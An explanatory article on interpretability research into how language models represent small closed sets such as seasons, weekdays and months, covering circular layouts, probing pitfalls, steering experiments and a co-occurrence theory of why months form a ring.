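# How language models represent small fixed sets such as ranks, zodiac signs and continents

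## Separate entries or a shared layout: the question and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Some of the words it learns belong to closed categories, which are small, fixed sets such as the four seasons, the twelve months, the seven days of the week and the ten decimal digits.

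Closed categories are useful for studying the internals of language models because people already agree on how the members relate. Winter comes just before spring and half a year from summer, so a researcher can check a model's vectors for the three words against those facts. No such check exists for "justice" and "mercy". The comparison can provide evidence about how the model stores knowledge. It might store facts about each season separately, with nothing that relates the four to one another (item-specific lookup), or it might place all four in one low-dimensional arrangement where distance or direction reflects the calendar (shared geometry).

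### Two ways to store a short list

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) express both ideas mathematically in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Let Φ(u) be the vector for an item u, and suppose a model must score how well item v answers a question about u. In what they call associative memory, the score is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). The vectors are arbitrary keys, nearly at right angles to one another, and the table W stores all the knowledge. In geometric memory, the simplest score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), with no table. The vectors themselves encode the relations, including those between items that never appeared together in training.

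For the seasons, a lookup table would hold four facts of the form "after winter comes spring". To find the season two steps after winter, the model would have to use the table twice. If the seasons were instead arranged as four points on a ring, the model could find the answer in one step, because summer lies opposite winter.

Experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a geometric layout even when a lookup table would be small enough and easy enough to learn. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to memorise which points are neighbours in an artificial star-shaped graph with many arms. The outermost and innermost points of an arm ended up with similar vectors, even when the training data contained only pairs of neighbours. Small versions of the networks could also fit the same kind of data with a lookup table when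 their vectors were frozen. On one tiny graph, the table took two training steps to form and the geometry took about a hundred.

These were symbolic graphs, though, and English sentences are messier. The transformers' layouts were also less orderly than those of a simpler network that could not store a table. Real models probably fall somewhere on a scale between the two hypotheses.

### The layouts that each hypothesis predicts

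If four entries are unrelated, every pair should be equally far apart. Four equidistant points form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. The general shape is called a regular simplex, and *Generation and frame characteristics of predefined evenly-distributed class centroids for pattern classification* (2021) gives the limit of n+1 equidistant points in a space of n dimensions. Seven unrelated weekdays would take up six dimensions, and twelve unrelated months would take up eleven. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), recurrent networks that learned to sort artificial texts into N unordered classes developed internal states resembling a regular simplex of N−1 dimensions. Researchers have reported similar many-cornered shapes for unordered categories in language models.

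Related members should need fewer dimensions than separate entries, and the distances between them should be unequal. Ranks might lie along a line, the members of a repeating cycle around a circle, places on a map with two coordinates, and groups within groups on a tree. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that language models and simpler word-vector models represent cyclic time as circles, historical time as open curves and geography as curved sheets.

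The seasons have no obvious map, but the other layouts imply different distances between them. In the distances below, spring to summer is one unit. The tree splits the year into a warm half (spring and summer) and a cold half, and the 2 given for it stands for any number above 1.

| Layout | Spring to summer | Spring to autumn | Spring to winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated entries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
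| Line from spring to winter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Circle | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Tree | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Real vectors never lie exactly in a row. "Summer" and "winter" both appear alongside "Olympics" and "solstice", so their vectors may be close for reasons unrelated to order. Unequal distances alone are therefore weak evidence for any particular shape.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare candidate layouts by writing each as a formula for the distance between two labels. For a circle, this is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle. For unordered clusters, it is 0 for the same label and 1 for different ones. They then look for the linear projection of the model's vectors that best reproduces those distances, and score it on examples left out of the fitting. The scores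 of different layouts are often close, so identifying the best one took many repeated runs.

One model can lay out the same dates in a circle or in separate clusters, depending on the task. In one of their experiments, models read sentences about people doing things on particular dates. The dates formed a circle at the last token when the prompt ended by asking who was first, but fell into separate clusters when the same context ended with a cue about who was born in spring. The claim that "the model represents dates as a circle" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset, and the same surely holds for circles.

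### The tools

Suppose a researcher writes twenty sentences such as "They moved house in winter", each in four versions, one per season, and runs all eighty through a model. At every layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation. Averaging the twenty "winter" activations at one layer gives a single point for winter, and doing the same for the other seasons gives a point for each.

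The activations in these studies mostly come from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of models, describes each layer as making two additions. An attention module adds information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP transforms what is at each position and adds the result. After any layer, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector for "winter" at layer 20 may therefore also contain traces of other words in the sentence, such as "moved house", and averaging over many sentences is a way to remove these traces.

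Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the eighty season activations along the top two reduces their thousands of dimensions to a flat picture. The method does not use the season labels, so it cannot fit the picture to them, but the directions of greatest variation may reflect something other than the season.

A linear probe is a linear map that the researcher fits, using the labels, to predict a known quantity from activations. To look for a ring, the researcher would assign the seasons to four evenly spaced points on a circle and fit the map that sends each activation as close as possible to its assigned point.

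Sparse autoencoders, which also need no labels, are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Finding one direction for winter and another for summer does not necessarily mean that the model stores each season as a separate entry. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, point out that the penalty encourages an autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they group similar directions before examining the shape that each group spans. They also give a formal criterion for a truly two-dimensional feature. A set of on-off switches, one per item, does not meet it, and their example of such a set is "breed of dog".

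The remaining two tools change the model's activations while it runs. Patching replaces part of an activation with its counterpart from another prompt. If a prompt asks which season follows winter, and the researcher swaps in the activation for "summer", the answer should change from spring to autumn. Steering moves an activation along a chosen direction or path. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) draw a smooth closed curve through the average activations for a category's members, subtract the average for the member in the prompt, and add any point on the curve. Applied to the seasons, their method could move the activation for "winter" a third of the way along the curve to "spring".

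### Few members, few possible orders

Coincidences are more likely with small sets because their items can be ordered in fewer ways. A sequence of n items has n! possible orders. On a circle, the starting point and direction are arbitrary, so dividing by n and then by 2 gives (n−1)!/2 different orders.

Four seasons can be arranged around a circle in only 3 distinct orders, ignoring rotation and reflection. A model that placed the seasons around a circle at random would put them in calendar order one time in three, so a plot showing the correct order would prove very little. Seven weekdays have 360 circular orders and twelve months have 19,958,400. A circle needs at least six members, which have 60 orders, for the probability of a chance match to fall below one in twenty. Chance matches are somewhat less likely on a line, because its starting point is not arbitrary. Four items on a line have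 12 orders up to reversal, and ten digits have 1,814,400.

The same arithmetic limits statistical tests. A common control shuffles the labels many times and records how often a shuffled version scores as well as the real one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, used 20 shuffles per category and notes that this made the smallest possible p-value 1/21, or about 0.048. More shuffles lower that minimum. For the circular order of the seasons, however, the p-value can't fall below one third with any number of shuffles, because only three different circular orders exist.

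A 1 in 360 chance is weaker evidence if a researcher looks at many plots. The top five principal components give ten possible planes per layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 320 plots. If these were independent, at least one would show the weekdays in order by luck about 59% of the time. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers are far from independent, but a circle found after a search still deserves a second test on fresh data or another model. Gupta and colleagues used a good test that doesn't need plots. They measured distances between the weekday averages in the full space and computed the shortest closed tour through all seven. The tour followed calendar order for every curve they fitted.

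### A probe can draw any circle

A more serious problem than luck is that a linear probe can always fit a ring to four unrelated entries. Four points in general position span three dimensions, and a linear map with an added constant can send them to any four positions. For example, the four corners of a regular tetrahedron form a square when viewed along the line joining the midpoints of two opposite edges. There are three such viewing directions, and each gives one of the three possible circular orders. A probe can therefore find the correct ring of seasons or either incorrect one, depending on the labels used to train it. The same holds for any n points that span n−1 dimensions, and a residual stream with thousands of dimensions has more than enough for a small set.

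Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show the effect in a simulation with two hidden quantities. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once the network was about 100 units wide. They recommend also predicting the activations from the known quantities, to see how much of the activations' variation the quantities account for. That share was about 0.2 for wide random networks and above 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights. The paper is about vision models, but the same reasoning applies to language models. For small sets, however, the share can be high even when the entries are unrelated. Unrelated entries spread their variation evenly over n−1 directions, where n is the number of entries, so any plane through them captures 2/(n−1) of it. This baseline is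 18% for twelve months but 67% for four seasons, which could be mistaken for strong support for a shared layout.

One defence is to limit the number of dimensions the probe can use. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components before fitting their circular probes. This is a real restriction for the twelve months, whose averages can span eleven dimensions. The seven weekday averages span at most six, so the probe is only one dimension short of being able to fit anything, and the limit would not restrict a probe for the four seasons at all.

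Another defence is to measure how well the probe does on random data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict that instead. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real labels, at 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity: 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) applies a related correction, subtracting the score of the same probe trained on random vectors.

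The random-label result also shows why new sentences are a poor test. A probe that has memorised a label for each word will get it right in any sentence, so the maximum accuracy on the control task is roughly the share of test words that also occurred in training. In a closed category, that share is normally 100%. If a probe is trained on "winter" in fifteen sentences and places it correctly in five more, this shows only that the probe recognises the word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives the same warning about its own control probes, whose training and test sets share words.

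The better test holds out one member, for example by fitting the probe on spring, summer and winter and then checking where it places autumn. If the activations form a flat ring, autumn should land in the empty quarter. If the entries are unrelated and equidistant, the simplest fit places autumn at the average of the other three targets, which is a third of the way out from the centre, on the side opposite autumn's place on the ring. Because the two hypotheses predict opposite directions, the test separates them clearly, but there are only four members to hold out and the four results are not independent.

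Shuffled labels are still useful alongside this, especially if the comparison words are well chosen. *Learning to Read Out* matches its random words to the real ones in frequency, length and several other surface properties, so that a probe cannot do better just because the members of a category are, say, all common and capitalised.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

If the seasons pass all of these tests, the layout is present in the activations at that layer and for those prompts. Two further claims often accompany this one, and each needs its own evidence.

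One claim about a shared layout is that the points between its members mean something. A researcher can draw a smooth curve through four points whether or not the model uses the positions in between. Gupta and colleagues call the belief that these positions stand for real intermediate values the continuous manifold assumption. They ask for two kinds of evidence: ordinary text should produce activations in the gaps, and activations there should affect the model's output in a way that fits an intermediate value. For the seasons, a phrase like "the last days of winter" should produce an activation partway between winter and spring, and steering "winter" to that position should make the model write about thawing snow. The four seasons could form a perfect ring even in a model that meets neither condition.

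The other claim is that the model computes with the layout. Finding the layout in a model is not enough to show this. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, arranges the weekdays in a circle but fails almost completely at questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Interventions give stronger evidence, though how strong depends largely on what the researcher changes. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the few dimensions that held their date layouts, and accuracy fell, while the same noise in random subspaces of similar size had no noticeable effect. The model therefore needs those dimensions, but it might need them only to tell one date from another, which a lookup table also requires.

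Patching has the same weakness. Suppose a researcher moves "winter" to the position of "summer" in the plane of the ring, and the model's answer for "one season later" changes from spring to autumn. The model may be using the position only to identify the season, then looking up the answer in a table. To show that the model uses the geometry, a researcher has to test whether a step measured on some seasons also works on another. They could measure how "one season later" rotates the activations for spring, summer and autumn, then apply the same rotation to winter. The result should be spring if the seasons share a layout, but a table of separate facts gives no reason to expect that.

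## Days of the week: seven points on a circle

The days of the week are the standard example of a small fixed set that language models represent in a shared geometry. In several models the seven days lie on a circle in calendar order, and moving a day's representation to another position on the circle changes the model's answers. Researchers disagree about whether the positions between the days mean anything.

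### Finding the circle

Engels and colleagues found the circle while searching GPT-2 for features that need more than one dimension. They took about 25,000 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned at layer 7 and grouped them into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. For each cluster, they ran text through the autoencoder and reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's directions. They then plotted each cluster's reconstructions as points along their principal components.

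They then scored the clouds on two indices, each meant to rule out features that only look two-dimensional. The separability index tests for two independent quantities plotted on the same plane, such as latitude and longitude. To compute it, the researchers rotated the plane through 1,000 angles, measured the mutual information between the points' horizontal and vertical coordinates at each angle (how much knowing one coordinate narrows down the other), and took the minimum. Independent quantities score near zero because their mutual information is near zero at some angle. A ring scores higher because, at every angle, knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two possibilities.

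The mixture index tests for on-off switches. It is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band across the plane. The band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. If a switch is usually off, most points have the same value in one direction, so one band can contain nearly all of them, whereas a band across a ring contains few.

Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters by multiplying separability by one minus the mixture index. The weekday cluster came 9th out of 1,000, years of the twentieth century came 15th and months came 28th. Combining the indices differently gave ranks of 8, 12 and 105, so the rank for months depends more on the formula. Neither index uses the calendar, so the fact that the days appear in the correct order is separate evidence.

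In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger model, the researchers grouped 65,536 directions with a simpler method and again found circles for days and months. They looked through about 2,000 of the clusters by eye and found no other clear case. They say they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses most of them.

The full shape is closer to a cone than a circle. The first principal component usually measured how strongly the cluster responded to a word, and the circle appeared in the second and third components.

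### Setting a day's position

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", pairing each day of the week with each step from one to seven days. They wrote 144 similar prompts for months.

| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

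GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle but does no better than guessing at problems that add days to a weekday. Mistral and Llama do much better, though both fail when the same kind of problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

The two larger models made different kinds of errors. Thirteen of Mistral's 18 errors were exactly one day too early. A slightly short rotation around a circle would produce this pattern, but so would miscounting. Mistral also failed all seven questions that added seven days, where the answer is the starting day. Of Llama's 20 errors, 18 were "Tuesday" or "Thursday", which looks more like a bias toward certain words than a small error in rotation.

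The main experiment changed the starting day inside the model while leaving the prompt alone. It had five steps:

1. Record the activation of the weekday token at one layer for all 49 prompts, and reduce these activations to their top five principal components.
2. Number the days from 0 to 6, and fit a linear probe that sends day α as close as possible to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a circle.
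3. Choose a different day as the target and work out its point on the circle.
4. Replace the weekday token's activation with the average over all prompts, adjusted so that the probe would read the target day from it.
5. Let the model finish, and compare its score for the original answer with its score for the answer that the target day would give.

The new activation consists of an average activation plus two numbers that specify a position on the circle. It contains nothing from a real prompt about the target day.

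In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day. It usually worked better than swapping only the top five components, probably because that swap leaves traces of the original day elsewhere in the activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies information about the day to the end of the prompt.

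A second experiment largely rules out the possibility that the five-dimensional probe created part of this circle. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's layer 8 activations onto the plane from the autoencoder cluster, and the days formed a circle there too. A linear map from one plane to another can rotate, stretch or slant a ring, but it can't change the order of the points around it, so the probe could not have produced the calendar order.

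Interventions in this plane also worked, raising the target answer above the original by an average of 2.01 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), or odds of about 7 to 1. Interventions with the ordinary probe averaged 2.58 logits, or about 13 to 1. However, when the researchers applied both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary probe had no effect, while the one from the autoencoder plane still moved the answer by 2.32 logits. The plane seems to be a more stable part of the model than the best-fitting probe at any one layer.

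The researchers also tried positions off the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. The pattern of Mistral's answers suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

These results show that the model uses the angle to identify the starting day, but not whether it finds the answer by rotating. Engels and colleagues found a hint of rotation at the last token of the prompt. They subtracted everything in Mistral's layer 25 activations that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days, and what remained formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. But a model could produce such a circle without rotating, and Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such questions.

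### Steering along a curve

In most of these plots the activations sat in seven clusters, with nothing between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate positions, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the weekday activations at layer 30. Activations for early times, including "morning", moved towards the previous day, and those for late times, including "evening", moved towards the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

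Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, treated the whole circle as a path along which a model can be steered. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the prompt's last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged these activations by correct answer, so the point for Wednesday is the average over every question whose answer is Wednesday. Then they fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

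The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a set of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. They measured how far apart two outputs, p and q, were using the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²). The outputs also form a circle, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the days next to its answer. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the study, says that when the answer is Monday, Sunday and Tuesday receive more probability than Thursday. It attributes both circles to the training text, where "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days.

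Wurgaft and colleagues then tested whether days that are far apart on one curve are also far apart on the other. They ran the same comparison on questions about months, letters ("the letter two after M") and ages ("Bob is 5 years older than Alice"). Letters and ages do not form a cycle, so their curves are open.

They also steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured the distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) between the model's output p and the nearest point q on the curve of natural outputs, then summed these distances over the path. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the curve and the second is for the straight line.

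| Task | Correlation with distance along the output curve | Total departure from natural outputs when steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look. For letters and ages, the researchers placed the points along the curves in their known order. The distance from C to Q along each curve is the sum of the steps between them, so it will be long on both curves even if the steps have unrelated lengths. This ordering does not inflate correlations between straight-line distances.

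The steering results are stronger evidence, because the model could have produced any output. When the researchers steered from Monday to Friday along the curve, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday on the way. When they steered along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the line, words that are not days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

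Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from outputs to activations. They chose a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search did not use the activation curve, but the paths it found bent towards that curve. For weekdays, the match (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

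All of this happened four layers before the output, in tasks where the answer is itself a member of the category. An activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday at that layer makes the model split its probability between two words. The activation may just blend two answers rather than represent a time between two days.

### Seven zones of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues argue that models represent the days of the week as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. Their first line of evidence relies on *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which described regions where small changes to a model's activations barely affect the output, and boundaries where the output changes sharply. These regions become more distinct with training and in larger models.

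Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that six models show similar resistance to small changes. They also found that models react more strongly to a change along a single meaningful direction, such as wealth or gender, than to an equally large change along a mixture of two such directions.

Activations from ordinary text tend to lie in these stable regions. If the positions between weekdays are also normal for the model, they should be about as stable as the weekdays themselves. If the model has only seven states, there should be seven stable zones with more sensitive gaps between them.

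Gupta and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the weekday's activation around the circle at layer 2, at constant speed, and measured the effect at the full stop. The response changed little near each day and quickly in between. This unevenness grew from layer to layer. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed much more smoothly.

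They then mapped sensitivity across the whole disc around the circle. At each position they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when each number in the layer 2 activation changes slightly. They used its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as a single measure of sensitivity in all directions. The map had seven areas of low sensitivity, one at each day of the week, which stretched inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

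The size of this effect depends a lot on the direction of the push. Each number below is the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Model | Pushes along the circle | All directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

Moving along the circle clearly has more effect in the gaps between days. But the gaps are only modestly more sensitive overall in Llama and Mistral, and barely more sensitive in GPT-2 XL.

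Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, and the results help explain why the two studies disagree. These prompts have two places to steer, the weekday in the question and the position just before the answer. Steering the weekday gave the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering the position before the answer had no effect until layer 18, but worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

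Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes when they steered the answer late in the model, whereas Gupta and colleagues found abrupt jumps when they steered the question's weekday early. Both findings can be true, because many layers remain after an early change, and few after a late one, that can pull an in-between activation towards one day or the other.

Even if the internal representation were continuous, the outputs might still move in steps because the model's vocabulary has a word for each of the seven days and none for the positions between them. Choosing sentences where a weekday is an unlikely next word reduces this risk. Weekdays received only 2.1% of the probability at the full stop of these sentences, compared with 73.9% at the answer position of the arithmetic questions. Even so, steering changed the logits of the weekday words considerably.

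As a control, Gupta and colleagues set the logits of 14 tokens (the seven day names, each with and without a leading space) to minus infinity so that the model could not produce them. They then recalculated the output probabilities. The response to steering became much smaller but kept its seven peaks. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same sevenfold pattern, and the tokens that showed it most strongly had nothing to do with weekdays. Their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens were.

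The weekday words therefore strengthen the pattern but do not fully explain it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes stable regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that a model normally produces.

### Looking for activations between the days

Sensitivity is indirect evidence, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would put an activation between two days. They tried the time of day, giving Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and measuring how far each clock time rotated the weekday's activation around the circle.

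The shifts went in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, but were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle worked like a clock with noon at the centre of each day, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Llama does represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

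An intervention gave the same result. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the expected hour from the model's predictions. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the expected time by about a minute. An equally large move along the "late" direction outside the circle made it 1.1 hours later, and the opposite move made it 1.8 hours earlier. This is good evidence that Llama does not use the weekday circle to predict the time of day. However, the original finding came from Mistral, and the main time-of-day results are for Llama.

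Doubt about which of two days is meant, such as Monday or Thursday, seems to move activations towards the centre of the circle rather than to a position between the days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. As the preference weakened, the activations at the full stop moved towards the centre but stayed in line with one of the two days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave similar results.

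Averaging the activations could easily have hidden this, because if half of them line up with Monday and half with Thursday, their mean falls between the two, where there may be no activations. The test is weakest for neighbouring days, whose clusters are too close together to separate cleanly.

An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues is consistent with these findings. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, which made it less certain of the answers. When grouped by the number of days added, the activations formed separate circles stacked into a curved cylinder. Greater uncertainty moved the activations from one circle to another rather than around a circle.

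For the broadest search, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the circle and analysed the remaining 32,799. At first the gaps between days seemed full, because the typical scatter of a single weekday was 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days.

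Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven versions with the same context, and subtracted their average activation from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the activations separated into seven clusters. Context had shifted all seven days together across the plane without rotating them around the circle.

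This search could find only certain kinds of intermediate value. Llama reads from left to right, so an activation at "Monday" can reflect "late on" before it but not "night" after it. Every excerpt also ended in one of the seven day names, which excluded other words for parts of the week. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had found that "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday on the circle of days, and that "winter" lies between December and January on the circle of months. Ordinary words can therefore fall between the named days or months, but this is weak evidence that the circle is continuous. A word that resembles both Saturday and Sunday would land between them even if the model stored it as a separate entry.

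### What each side can still claim

Wurgaft and colleagues' advice to follow the curve when moving Llama's answer from Monday to Friday through the days between still holds, because a straight line produces erratic outputs. Following the curve requires seven points in the right order and a late layer, and it works whether or not the positions between the points mean anything. Wurgaft and colleagues also make the larger claim that the curve is a core object in the model's representation. For weekdays, the evidence supports this for the seven points and their order, but much less for the curve between them.

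The newer results are consistent with the circle that Engels and colleagues found and with their evidence that a position on it determines the starting day. But their suggestion that the circle represents continuous time now looks unlikely, at least for Llama.

Gupta and colleagues have shown that time of day and uncertainty do not fill the gaps between weekdays in Llama, and that preceding text does not do so systematically, but some other quantity still might. Their conclusion also applies only to weekdays, which may be an unusually easy case because people rarely need a value between two days. Ages would be a harder test, since a child can be seven and a half, but the age curve has not been examined as closely. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour, where the shades between two named colours are as real as the named ones.

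## Months of the year: how word statistics produce a circle

Language models also arrange the twelve months in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace this to how often two months appear near each other in ordinary text, which depends mainly on how many months separate them. "January" appears near "February" about as often as "November" appears near "December", but "January" appears near "July" less often. The researchers prove that this pattern is enough to produce a circle in a simple kind of language model, and they argue that it shapes larger models too.

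### From word counts to vectors

The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec and GloVe, which are older and simpler than today's language models. A word embedding model gives each word the same vector in every sentence and learns only from co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near each other.

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i in the training text, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear within the same short window. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The theory uses a normalised measure of the difference:

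M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 for words that appear together twice that often, and −2 for words that never appear together. For most pairs it is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), a much older measure called pointwise mutual information.

In 2025 Karkada and three other researchers showed that training word2vec is roughly equivalent to choosing vectors whose dot products match M* as closely as possible for every pair of words:

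wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ M*ᵢⱼ

The values of M* for all pairs form a square table, or matrix, with one row and one column per word. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its pattern when the matrix multiplies it and changes only in scale. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The vectors that best match M* take their coordinates from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If eigenvector n assigns the number Φᵢₙ to word i and has eigenvalue λₙ, the word's coordinate in dimension n is

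wᵢₙ = Φᵢₙ √λₙ

If the vectors have enough dimensions, the layout of the months therefore depends only on the eigenvectors of the matrix's twelve-by-twelve block for the months.

### Why the calendar gives sines and cosines

If M* for two months depends only on the gap d between them, we can write it as C(d). The months' part of the matrix then contains only seven different numbers, C(0) to C(6), because a gap of seven months in one direction is a gap of five in the other. Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors always include waves.

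To see why, number the months m = 0 to 11 and give each one the height of a wave that completes k cycles a year, cos(θm), where θ = 2πk/12. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each month's height with a weighted sum of all twelve heights. The months that come d steps before and d steps after month m have the same weight, so together they contribute

C(d) [cos(θ(m−d)) + cos(θ(m+d))] = 2C(d) cos(θd) × cos(θm)

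The last factor is the original height of month m, and everything before it is the same for all twelve months. Adding up the contributions from every gap therefore multiplies the whole wave by a single constant, which is its eigenvalue:

λₖ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos θ + 2C(2) cos 2θ + … + 2C(5) cos 5θ + C(6) cos 6θ

A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so the waves for k = 1 to 5 come in pairs. The wave for k = 0 is the same for every month, and it disappears when the average month is subtracted. Month m then lies at

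√(1/6) × [√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …]

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, with consecutive months 30 degrees apart. These coordinates are also the top two principal components if λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. λ₁ is the largest when co-occurrence falls steadily as the gap between months grows, because a wave has a large eigenvalue if months that often appear together have similar heights on it, and the slowest wave fits this description best.

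The second pair of coordinates goes round twice a year, so January and July land on the same spot. In a three-dimensional plot, this twice-yearly wave lifts the ring at two opposite points and lowers it halfway between them, making a saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringles crisp. Faster waves add finer ripples to the ring.

The five pairs of waves and the one unpaired wave, which alternates up and down every month, fill eleven dimensions, as twelve unrelated months would. In this theory, separate entries and a shared circle are therefore extremes of a continuous range, which depends on how evenly the variation is spread across those dimensions. Unrelated months have eleven equal eigenvalues, while months with a strong calendar pattern have most of their variation in the first few dimensions.

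### A worked example with four seasons

The four seasons are few enough to work out by hand. Give each season a similarity of 1 to itself, a to its two neighbours and b to the season opposite. These are invented numbers standing in for M*. The four eigenvalues are

- 1 + 2a + b, for the constant pattern that centring removes
- 1 − b, twice, for the cosine and sine that form the ring
- 1 − 2a + b, for a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 around the year

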